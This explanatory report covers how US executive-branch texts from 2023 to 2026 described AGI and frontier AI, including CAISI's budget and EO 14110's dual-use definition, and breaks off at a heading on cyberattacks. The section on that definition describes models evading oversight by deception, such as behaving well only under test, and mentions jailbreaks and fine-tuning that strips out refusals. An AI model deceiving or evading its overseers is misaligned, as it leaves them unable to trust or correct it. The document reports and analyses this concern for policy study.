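# How the US executive branch has described AGI and frontier AI capabilities, 2023 to 2026

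## The documents, the speakers and the terms

Since 2023, the executive branch of the United States government (the president, the White House staff and the federal departments) has issued a series of official texts about artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed the first large one in October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and has since signed several of his own. Most of these texts assign work to agencies, but to do that their drafters also had to describe how capable AI systems were or were expected to become. Officials also described AI capabilities in speeches and interviews. The descriptions range from a list of dangerous tasks that a model might perform to an order that renames the field "Super Intelligence".

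Nine texts carry most of the record.

| Date | Text | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Executive order | Safe development and use of AI |
| October 24, 2024 | NSM-25 (Biden) | National security memorandum | Frontier AI in defense and intelligence |
| November 2024 | Annual report of the US-China Commission | Advice to Congress | Proposal for a program to build AGI |
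| January 20, 2025 | Executive Order 14148 (Trump) | Executive order | Revocation of Executive Order 14110, among others |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan (Trump) | Policy plan | Removing obstacles to AI development |
| November 24, 2025 | Executive Order 14363 (Trump) | Executive order | The Genesis Mission, AI for scientific research |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (Trump) | Executive order | AI and cybersecurity |
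| June 5, 2026 | NSPM-11 (Trump) | National security memorandum | Frontier models for national security staff |
| September 29, 2026 | Executive Order 14434 (Trump) | Executive order | The name "Super Intelligence" |

This report dates orders and memoranda by when they were signed. The Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, publishes orders some days later, so other accounts sometimes date them differently. It published the Genesis Mission order on November 28, 2025, as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), and Executive Order 14409 on June 5, 2026, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump signed NSPM-11 also on June 5.

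The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is not part of the executive branch. Congress created it in 2000 to report on how economic relations with China affect US security. Party leaders in the House and Senate choose its twelve members, and no agency has to act on its recommendations. The chronology includes it because its proposal for an AGI program was part of the same debate as the White House texts. The proposal came less than a month after NSM-25 and two weeks after Trump's election.

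### What each kind of text can do

An executive order is a signed directive from the president, usually to the agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the force of each order therefore depends on the power behind it. A president must rely either on Article II, which vests the executive power in the president, or on a power that Congress has delegated.

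The president directs federal agencies and can usually set them tasks and deadlines by executive order, but generally needs a statute to impose requirements on companies. In Executive Order 14110, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to have the Commerce Department collect reports from the developers of very large models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 instead asked developers to let the government examine new models before release. That review is voluntary, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it could miss important systems if major developers decline to take part.

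An executive order has limits even within the government. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from its definition of "agency". A lack of funding can also limit an order. Executive Order 14409 calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request to fund one in fiscal year 2027.

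Executive orders stay in force after a president leaves office until a court strikes them down, Congress overrides them where it has the power to, or a president revokes them with a new order. Revoking an order requires no notice period or consultation with the other branches. Richards gave the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors post notices about union membership. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009. Congress steps in much less often. It has modified under 4 percent of executive orders, according to one count that Richards cited.

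A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to the defense, intelligence and related agencies. Biden's are labeled NSM and Trump's NSPM, for "national security presidential memorandum". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal force depends on its substance, whatever it is called. The law requires the Federal Register to print executive orders, except those that concern only federal agencies and staff, but it prints a memorandum only if the president determines that it has general legal effect. Part of a memorandum can also stay secret, and NSM-25 came with a classified annex. A president can revoke a memorandum with a signature. On January 14, 2025, Biden revoked NSPM-5, a memorandum on Cuba from Trump's first term, and six days later Trump rescinded Biden's revocation.

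An action plan sets out what an administration means to do, but it isn't binding, and a later administration can drop it without revoking anything. Its proposals take effect only when the president signs an order, an agency uses a power it already has, or Congress passes a law or provides money. In Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025 (reproduced in the US Code notes on CustomsMobile, a customs law website), Trump gave his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto 180 days to write the 2025 plan. On July 23 he signed orders on data-center permits and AI exports, which gave agencies instructions in two of the areas the plan covered.

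Agency rules bind companies most directly. An agency can issue a rule only under a power that Congress has given it, and the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to publish a proposal and take comments first. Companies can challenge a rule in court under that act, but the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under it. Repealing a rule normally requires the same procedure. This process can be slow. The Commerce Department proposed a standing reporting rule for developers of large AI models in September 2024 and had not finished it when Biden left office four months later.

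Speeches, interviews and social media posts have no legal force, and an official can drop a claim by making a different one. Courts can still take them into account. In a 2018 case, a federal appeals court considered Trump's public statements when it interpreted his order on "sanctuary" jurisdictions. Such statements can also go much further than the order they concern, which makes them a poor guide to what it does. Executive Order 14434 puts no obligation on private parties and contains no penalties, but according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), Trump posted on October 8, 2026, that the White House considers anyone who still uses the term "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY".

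### The revocation of January 20, 2025

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, on the day of his second inauguration. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which gives AI no special attention. Its opening section covers diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI. Most of the text is a list, and Biden's AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump rescinded 78 orders and memoranda at once, by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

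So the revocation is poor evidence of any view about what AI could do. It fulfilled a campaign promise by the Republican Party, which had pledged to repeal the order, which it said stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*. Three days later, Trump gave much the same reason in Executive Order 14179, calling existing policies barriers to American AI innovation. Both claims were about regulation and did not address how fast the technology was moving.

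Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. In Executive Order 14179, Trump therefore also told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI.

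Some of Biden's AI policy survived Trump's first day in office. NSM-25 was not among the 78 Biden actions Trump revoked that day. Trump ordered only a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days. Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed on January 14, 2025 to speed the building of AI infrastructure, stayed in force until July 23. The Congressional Research Service noted that certain tasks in the later Executive Order 14409 are similar to tasks in Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked.

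### Who drafts and who speaks

Specialist staff probably write what an executive order says about AI capabilities, even though the president signs it. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft order goes to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, then to the Justice Department, which checks its form and legality, then to the Federal Register's staff, who check for clerical errors, and then back to the president. Other interested agencies comment before the draft returns to the president. Richards, drawing on another scholar's interviews with former officials, wrote that orders commonly go through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments, and that presidents are usually not directly involved at that stage. Presidents can bypass the procedure and sometimes have.

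Five offices matter most in this report. The national security adviser heads the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates defense, intelligence and foreign policy and usually produces national security memoranda. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science, and Trump has asked his science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by late November 2026. The Commerce Department contains the export-control bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). The department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright leads the Genesis Mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster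 AI Use*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads work on the classified AI tests in Executive Order 14409.

Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department was the main point of contact for developers. By 2026, much of the work had moved to security and intelligence offices. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 Trump chose Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

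The officials who talk about AI in public are mostly the presidents and a few advisers. Under Biden, the advisers included Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI. Under Trump, they have included David Sacks, an investor who became special adviser for AI and crypto in 2025, and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser.

### The technical terms

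Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to produce a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

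10,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Outsiders who do not know the hardware often estimate the computation used to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. By this rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

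Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If a better training method reaches the same test score with 5 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25, efficiency has doubled. If it doubled every year, the same score would take an eighth as much compute after three years. This is a problem for rules with a fixed compute threshold, because models below the threshold keep getting more capable.

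A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Benchmarks make models comparable, but once the best models all score near the top, a benchmark cannot show which is stronger or how much they have improved since.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 and is not one now. Directives need a more fixed definition. Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, broadly trained model that performs well at tasks posing serious security risks, or could easily be modified to do so. Trump's Executive Order 14409 uses the term "covered frontier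 model", which depends on cyber capabilities alone. The order contains no definition and gave officials 60 days to settle on one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. A system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a lawyer, and learn a new profession about as well as a person, would qualify on most definitions. Some speakers require only that the system do most computer-based jobs, while others require it to equal the best experts, so two officials can give different dates for AGI even if they expect the same technical progress.

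In technical use, superintelligence goes well beyond that. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain. An example would be a system that outperforms the best scientists in every field by as much as chess programs outperform the best human players.

The federal term "Super Intelligence", two words with capitals, has a different meaning. Since September 29, 2026, it has been the proper federal name for whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, under Executive Order 14434 (full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The statute defines this, in short, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. Biden used the same definition in 2023. It sets no minimum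 level of ability, so it includes email spam filters as well as frontier models.

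## How far a statement shows what a government believes

An administration can call AI "Super Intelligence" without expecting machines to surpass people. One that does expect AGI may not say so publicly. A statement is evidence of a belief only to the extent that officials would have been less likely to make it if they didn't hold that belief.

### From a statement to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let B be the claim that an administration expects AGI within four years, and E the thing that its officials said or did. Then

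P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given not B) × P(not B)].

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% chance that B is true. The president then gives a speech calling AI the most important technology in history. An administration that expects AGI soon would give that speech with a probability of 80%. One that doesn't might still give it with a probability of 60%, because the speech also pleases investors and makes the president look modern. The new estimate is

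0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%.

Now suppose that the administration instead takes several billion dollars from programs its own voters like and spends them on preparing for AGI. Even a government that expected AGI might not do this, so give it 40%. A government that did not expect AGI would do it perhaps 5% of the time. The estimate becomes

0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 77%.

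The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how many times more likely it is from an administration that believes the claim than from one that does not. That ratio is 1.33 for the speech and 8 for the spending. The spending is therefore far better evidence of belief, even though a believing administration is only half as likely to spend the money as to give the speech.

Inaction is also evidence, though usually weaker. The probability that the administration does not spend the money is 60% if it holds the belief and 95% if it does not, so not spending lowers the estimate from 30% to about 21%. Repeated statements can make the estimate too high if they are treated as independent. Ten independent speeches, each with a ratio of 1.33, would raise it from 30% to 88%. But ten speeches from one White House share writers and talking points, so the later ones add very little.

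Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real administration. The formula is still useful because readers of official statements tend not to consider how likely the officials were to say the same thing even if they didn't believe it, and using the formula requires them to.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

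An example in their framework shows why. An agency knows how serious an AI risk is on a scale from 0 to 10, with every level equally likely. A committee in Congress wants to spend an amount equal to the level, in millions of dollars, and the agency always wants $1 million more than that. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the amount spent and the amount it wants. If the committee believed exact reports, the agency would report 5 when the level was 4, so the committee cannot rely on them. The most the agency can credibly report is whether the level is below or above 3. The committee then spends the average of the reported range, $1.5 million or $6.5 million. At a level of exactly 3, the agency wants $4 million, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to misreport. If the agency wanted $2.5 million more than the committee, its messages would convey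 no information.

How much a statement can reveal depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything when their interests are identical and nothing when they are directly opposed. This suggests trusting officials' general claims about AI more than their precise ones. An official who wants a larger budget may credibly convey that AI matters a good deal, but the same official's date for AGI deserves less trust.

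Most official statements carry some risk for the speaker, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to claims that the receiver can verify. Testimony to Congress falls somewhere between the two, since lying there can be a crime and members can ask follow-up questions. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) adds that even a diplomatic threat made only in words can be informative, because it may damage the wider relationship, which a less determined state has reason to avoid. A warning about AI that alarms allies or markets could be informative for a similar reason.

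### Costly signals and indices

Research on international conflict helps explain why acts can be more convincing than talk. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a message costly. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilization, or tie their hands by making a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In AI policy, buying computers for a testing program sinks costs, and a president who publicly promises the program by a certain date ties his hands. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves do both, because they cost money immediately and also change what a leader stands to lose by backing down.

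The leaders in Fearon's account were trying to convince rival states, whereas an agency that hires staff to test AI models is usually just trying to test them. Robert Jervis's older distinction between signals and indices fits the agency's case better. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains the distinction, which Jervis made in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). An actor can send signals with little effort, but indices are hard to use for deception because they take too many resources or are too much a part of the actor's makeup. A budget that officials wrote without much thought for outside readers is closer to an index than a press release is.

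An expensive action is evidence of a belief only if it would make less sense to a government without that belief. Data centers are expensive, but a government that expects AI to provide only useful office software also has good reason to build them. Preparing for AI systems that can do most people's jobs would be stronger evidence that a government expects such systems.

Observers also tend to trust the kind of evidence they usually work with, as a budget analyst does with budgets. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organizational interests affect which indicators people treat as credible, and that political leaders and intelligence agencies therefore read the same adversary differently.

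### Whose belief?

This report has so far treated "the administration" as a single actor with a single belief. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, challenged that way of explaining policy. In the 1968 version of the paper, he argued that a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors makes government policy. He analyzed the US blockade of Cuba in three ways: as a rational choice by one decision-maker, as the output of organizations with their own constraints, and as the result of politics among officials.

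In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. The basic caution does not depend on the details of the models, though. If the Commerce Department asks for more AI testers and the White House dismisses their director, each act is evidence about the people who carried it out, and it is a mistake to average the two into one opinion.

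### Six tests for official statements

These points lead to six questions that apply to any official text or remark about AI capabilities.

1. Who drafted it? A careful phrase in an executive order may record what specialist staff thought, while a social media post is better evidence about the president or his communications team.
2. For which audience? A speech to investors, a request to Congress and a warning to China each give the speaker a different reason to exaggerate or play down.
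3. At what cost? The cost can be money, political support, or a quarrel with a powerful company.
4. With what deadline or money? A date lets outsiders check whether officials followed through, and funding shows what they gave up elsewhere.
5. Was the speaker still in office? Serving officials have a policy to defend. Former ones, such as Ben Buchanan, who discussed AGI in an interview after he left the White House, are freer to talk but may be protecting their record.
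6. Do private and public accounts agree? Leaks and testimony can confirm a public claim or undercut it, although anonymous sources have motives of their own.

### The federal testing office, 2023 to 2026

The AI Safety Institute is a good case for these tests because its work depends on how capable officials think AI is. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its tasks included evaluating advanced models. Biden later gave it testing duties in NSM-25.

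Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials said dropping the word "safety" reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. The Commerce Department kept the center inside NIST and told it to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California who wants to establish the center permanently in law, said in January 2026 that it had many of the same functions under Presidents Biden and Trump.

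Trump's order of September 2026 changed the center's name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page of the same name describes the center's role almost exactly as NIST (2025) had sixteen months earlier, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems", so the new name required no visible change in that role.

The language around the center was much grander. On October 4, 2026, Trump posted that many people say Super Intelligence is "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House declares on its new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. Both statements addressed the general public, and neither required spending or committed anyone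 to a date. Trump also attributed the comparison to other people.

#### Money

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the center $10 million in fiscal year 2026 (which began in October 2025), the same as in each of the two years before. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the 2026 agreement as providing "up to" that amount. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the current level slightly higher, at $11.0 million, and proposes $28.0 million for 2027.

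| Year or proposal | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Money from Congress |
| 2025 | $10 million | Money from Congress |
| 2026 | $10 million | Money from Congress |
| 2027 | $28.0 million | The administration's request |
| H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill | $20 million a year | Permission to spend, which Congress would still have to fund |
| Obernolte's own estimate | About $100 million a year | What he thinks the work will need |

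The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer projects. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore estimates the center's 2026 resources at about $15 million, and says the British government's AI Security Institute has almost six times that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the British budget with the $10 million alone and makes it about eight times as large. By either comparison, Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

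The center's $10 million was about half of 1 percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST for 2026. The administration pledged far more for using AI. In July 2026 it promised $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even spread over ten years, that would be 50 times the center's appropriation each year.

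#### Staff

The American center is small, with less than a third as many staff as the British institute, according to Transformer, but many people in the field rate its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as director, but the White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted once it realized he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him that month and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became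 CAISI's acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November.

#### Legal standing

No statute establishes the center, so an administration can reorganize or drop it without asking Congress. Developers also have no legal obligation to give it their models or act on its findings. A Senate committee approved a bill to make it permanent in 2024, and four senators introduced a new version in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill on June 25. The bill would require the Commerce Department to appoint a qualified director within three months of its becoming law (House Science Committee, 2026).

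The center's informal standing also weakened in 2026. Transformer describes the center as peripheral when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it seems to have tested the technology days before. The main participants were senior White House and cabinet officials. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White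 House office. Critics fear the move will expose the center's findings to political pressure, while others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money.

### Does a small budget mean low expectations?

There are good reasons to doubt that both administrations were insincere in what they said about AI, though a simple reading of these figures suggests they were.

Congress decides how much agencies get. The center's appropriation stayed the same from 2024 to 2026, under two presidents with very different AI policies, so it is weak evidence of what either of them expected. The president's request is better evidence. For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget by $17.0 million while cutting NIST as a whole to $854.0 million, 28 percent below the 2026 level, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. Gates and Szakal listed cyber, chemical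 and biological threats among the subjects for the larger center, along with "assessing the state of AI progress". By the tests above, the request is stronger evidence than Trump's post because budget staff prepared it for a process that forces choices between programs, and it specified a sum and a year.

Congress is only part of the explanation, though, because it has often been more generous to NIST than the White House has. For 2026 the administration requested a $325 million cut to the agency, and MeriTalk reports that a House subcommittee voted for an increase instead. In April 2026, House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work, including the center (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The center can also get money by other routes, as the modernization loan shows. Even $28 million, more than double the old figure, would be about a third of what Britain spends.

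Intelligence budgets are mostly secret, so they could hide further spending, such as the cost of the National Security Agency's classified AI tests. The public has also seen less of the center's own work since June. Hidden spending is especially plausible for 2026, but the claim is hard to test because it could explain away any public figure. Some public evidence counts against a well-funded secret substitute for the center. The 2027 request would have the center lead US testing of commercial AI. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", and explained that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn much more in industry. It was easy for him to agree because he was answering a sponsor of the center's bill, but he was also a serving official admitting to a shortage in his own government's testing program.

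A harder objection to answer is that an administration could expect AGI within a few years and still think companies should do most of the testing, because they have the models, the computers and the engineers. That view would fit the voluntary accord of September 2026, in which Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". It fits the removal of Burns less well, since a preference for private testing is no reason to dismiss a former Anthropic researcher. The dismissal is better evidence of hostility toward Anthropic than of any forecast about AI.

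The export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that some officials took the models' existing capabilities seriously, even though they sidelined the government's own testers in the same months. Blocking a leading American developer's products is politically and commercially damaging, and officials who thought of the models as ordinary software would have had little reason to do it. The controls are weaker evidence that officials expected AGI, since a government can fear what a model does today without expecting AI to match people at most work within four years.

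Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a government expecting AGI within four years has a 70% chance of leaving its testing office's budget at about $10 million, for the reasons above, and that a government without that expectation has a 90% chance of doing so. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance that the government expected AGI within four years would lower it to 25% after seeing the budget. The center's small budget is decent evidence that neither Congress nor the White House made public testing a priority, but only weak evidence about when officials expected AGI.

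## The dangerous capabilities named in Executive Order 14110

Section 3(k) of Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model". Its definition is the earliest detailed account in this record of what a dangerous AI model would be able to do. Other sections used the term to specify which developers had to give the government information and which models agencies should learn to test. The definition is no longer in force, but it is still good evidence of what officials expected in October 2023, and by late 2026 developers had published enough about their models to check those expectations.

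### The five conditions

A model has to meet all five conditions to fall under the definition.

| Condition | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training data | The training material covers many subjects | A program trained only on chess games |
| Generally uses self-supervision | The model learns mainly by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without people labeling the answers | An X-ray classifier trained on images that doctors labeled |
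| At least tens of billions of parameters | The model is large | A small model that runs on a phone |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | People can use it for many purposes | A weather-forecasting model |
| High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, or easily modified to reach it | The model is dangerous, or nearly so | A large chatbot that is no more use to an attacker than a search engine |

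The leading language models of 2023 easily met the first four conditions, so the fifth is mainly what separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. Because the second condition includes the word "generally", a language model can still meet it after developers finish it with some training on human ratings, as they usually do.

The order's size condition, "at least tens of billions" of parameters, is imprecise. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report the order required, puts models with fewer than 10 billion parameters outside the definition. The report came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. A literal reader might put the minimum at 20 billion. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the 13-billion version meets the size condition on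 NTIA's reading but not on the literal one.

The fifth condition covers risks to security, national economic security, and national public health or safety. The order introduces its three examples of dangerous performance with "such as", so a model could also qualify through an ability the order does not list.

### The three examples

The first example is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that guides an amateur past the mistakes that normally stop amateurs would count, but one that only saves a virologist time would not. NTIA pointed out that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, because someone must still produce the pathogen or chemical, which takes equipment and laboratory skill. A model that only repeats published facts therefore lowers the barrier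 very little.

The second capability is enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and exploiting it means using code to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. The model has to help with both steps against a wide range of targets, so a tool that finds bugs in one company's billing program would not be enough.

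The third danger is a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order does not say who does the evading, but the natural reading includes the model itself. Examples would be a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, or one that hides what it has done from the people checking its work. Unlike the other two, this danger does not require a malicious user.

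The order gives no source for its examples. The weapons and cyber examples resemble subjects that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test for. A second list in the order matches those promises more closely. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), developers were to report any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The drafters probably based this second list on the companies' promises. Those promises don't explain the deception example, however, which appears neither in them nor in the second list.

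### Easy modification and safeguards

A model also meets the fifth condition if someone could easily modify it to perform well at a dangerous task. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new examples. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which exposes an ability it already had, or add ability, for instance by training the model on specialized chemistry data. Both cost far less than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. The order does not define "easily" in money, time or skill, so it is unclear whether a change that takes a specialist a weekend would count.

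Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still qualifies if its developer gives it to users with technical safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents is therefore covered if its underlying model could answer them well.

The order's definition applies to a model regardless of its safeguards, because safeguards can fail separately from the model. Users find prompts that get around them (known as jailbreaks), and thieves could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A definition that took account of safeguards might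 cover Mythos and exempt Fable, but the order's definition would cover both or neither.

### What the drafters assumed in 2023

The dangerous capabilities named in the order were mostly those of models that did not exist yet. The order imposed reporting duties on companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, and directed the Energy Department to build testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities. Nine months later, NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could get from the internet. NTIA was less definite about cyberattacks. It thought AI might just continue an existing trend toward easier hacking, and that the most significant near-term help to attackers might be with phishing and similar tricks.

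Officials also assumed that dangerous models would be large, which was reasonable in 2023, when the most capable language models were very large. But the definition doesn't require AGI. A model could meet it by being good at finding software flaws, even if it were worse than an average office worker at most other things. The definition therefore shows that officials took specific dangers seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they expected machines to match people's general abilities.

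The deception example is more revealing, because in 2023 many people regarded the loss of human control over AI as science fiction, yet someone in the drafting process thought it belonged in a presidential order beside chemical weapons and cyberattacks. But including it committed the government to little. The order told the Energy Department to build tools for nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats, and gave NIST cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of what its new evaluations should cover. Neither instruction mentions deception. By the tests in the previous section, the weapons and cyber examples are better evidence of official concern, because the drafters attached work and deadlines to them.

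### The definition applied to 2026 models

#### Weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. In a review of Anthropic's judgment on an earlier model, MCNAIR described CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons.

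This is very close to the order's first example, which does not require the weapon to be new. The match is imperfect because a person with a basic technical background knows more than some non-experts. But if Anthropic's classification is right, Opus 5.5 very probably meets the fifth condition, and the company's decision to release it with expanded biological safeguards would not change that. Anthropic withheld the higher classification because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had already considered disqualifying in Claude Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts, but they do not exclude it from the order's definition, because the example concerns only help for non-experts.

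The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, the developer. METR (2026), an outside testing organization, evaluated Opus 5.5 before release, but it examined whether the model would speed up AI research and did not set out to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds. "Treats as having" can describe a precaution as well as a measured result. Even so, a leading developer now handles its models as if they had an ability that the Commerce Department could not find in any model in July 2024.

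#### Cyberattacks

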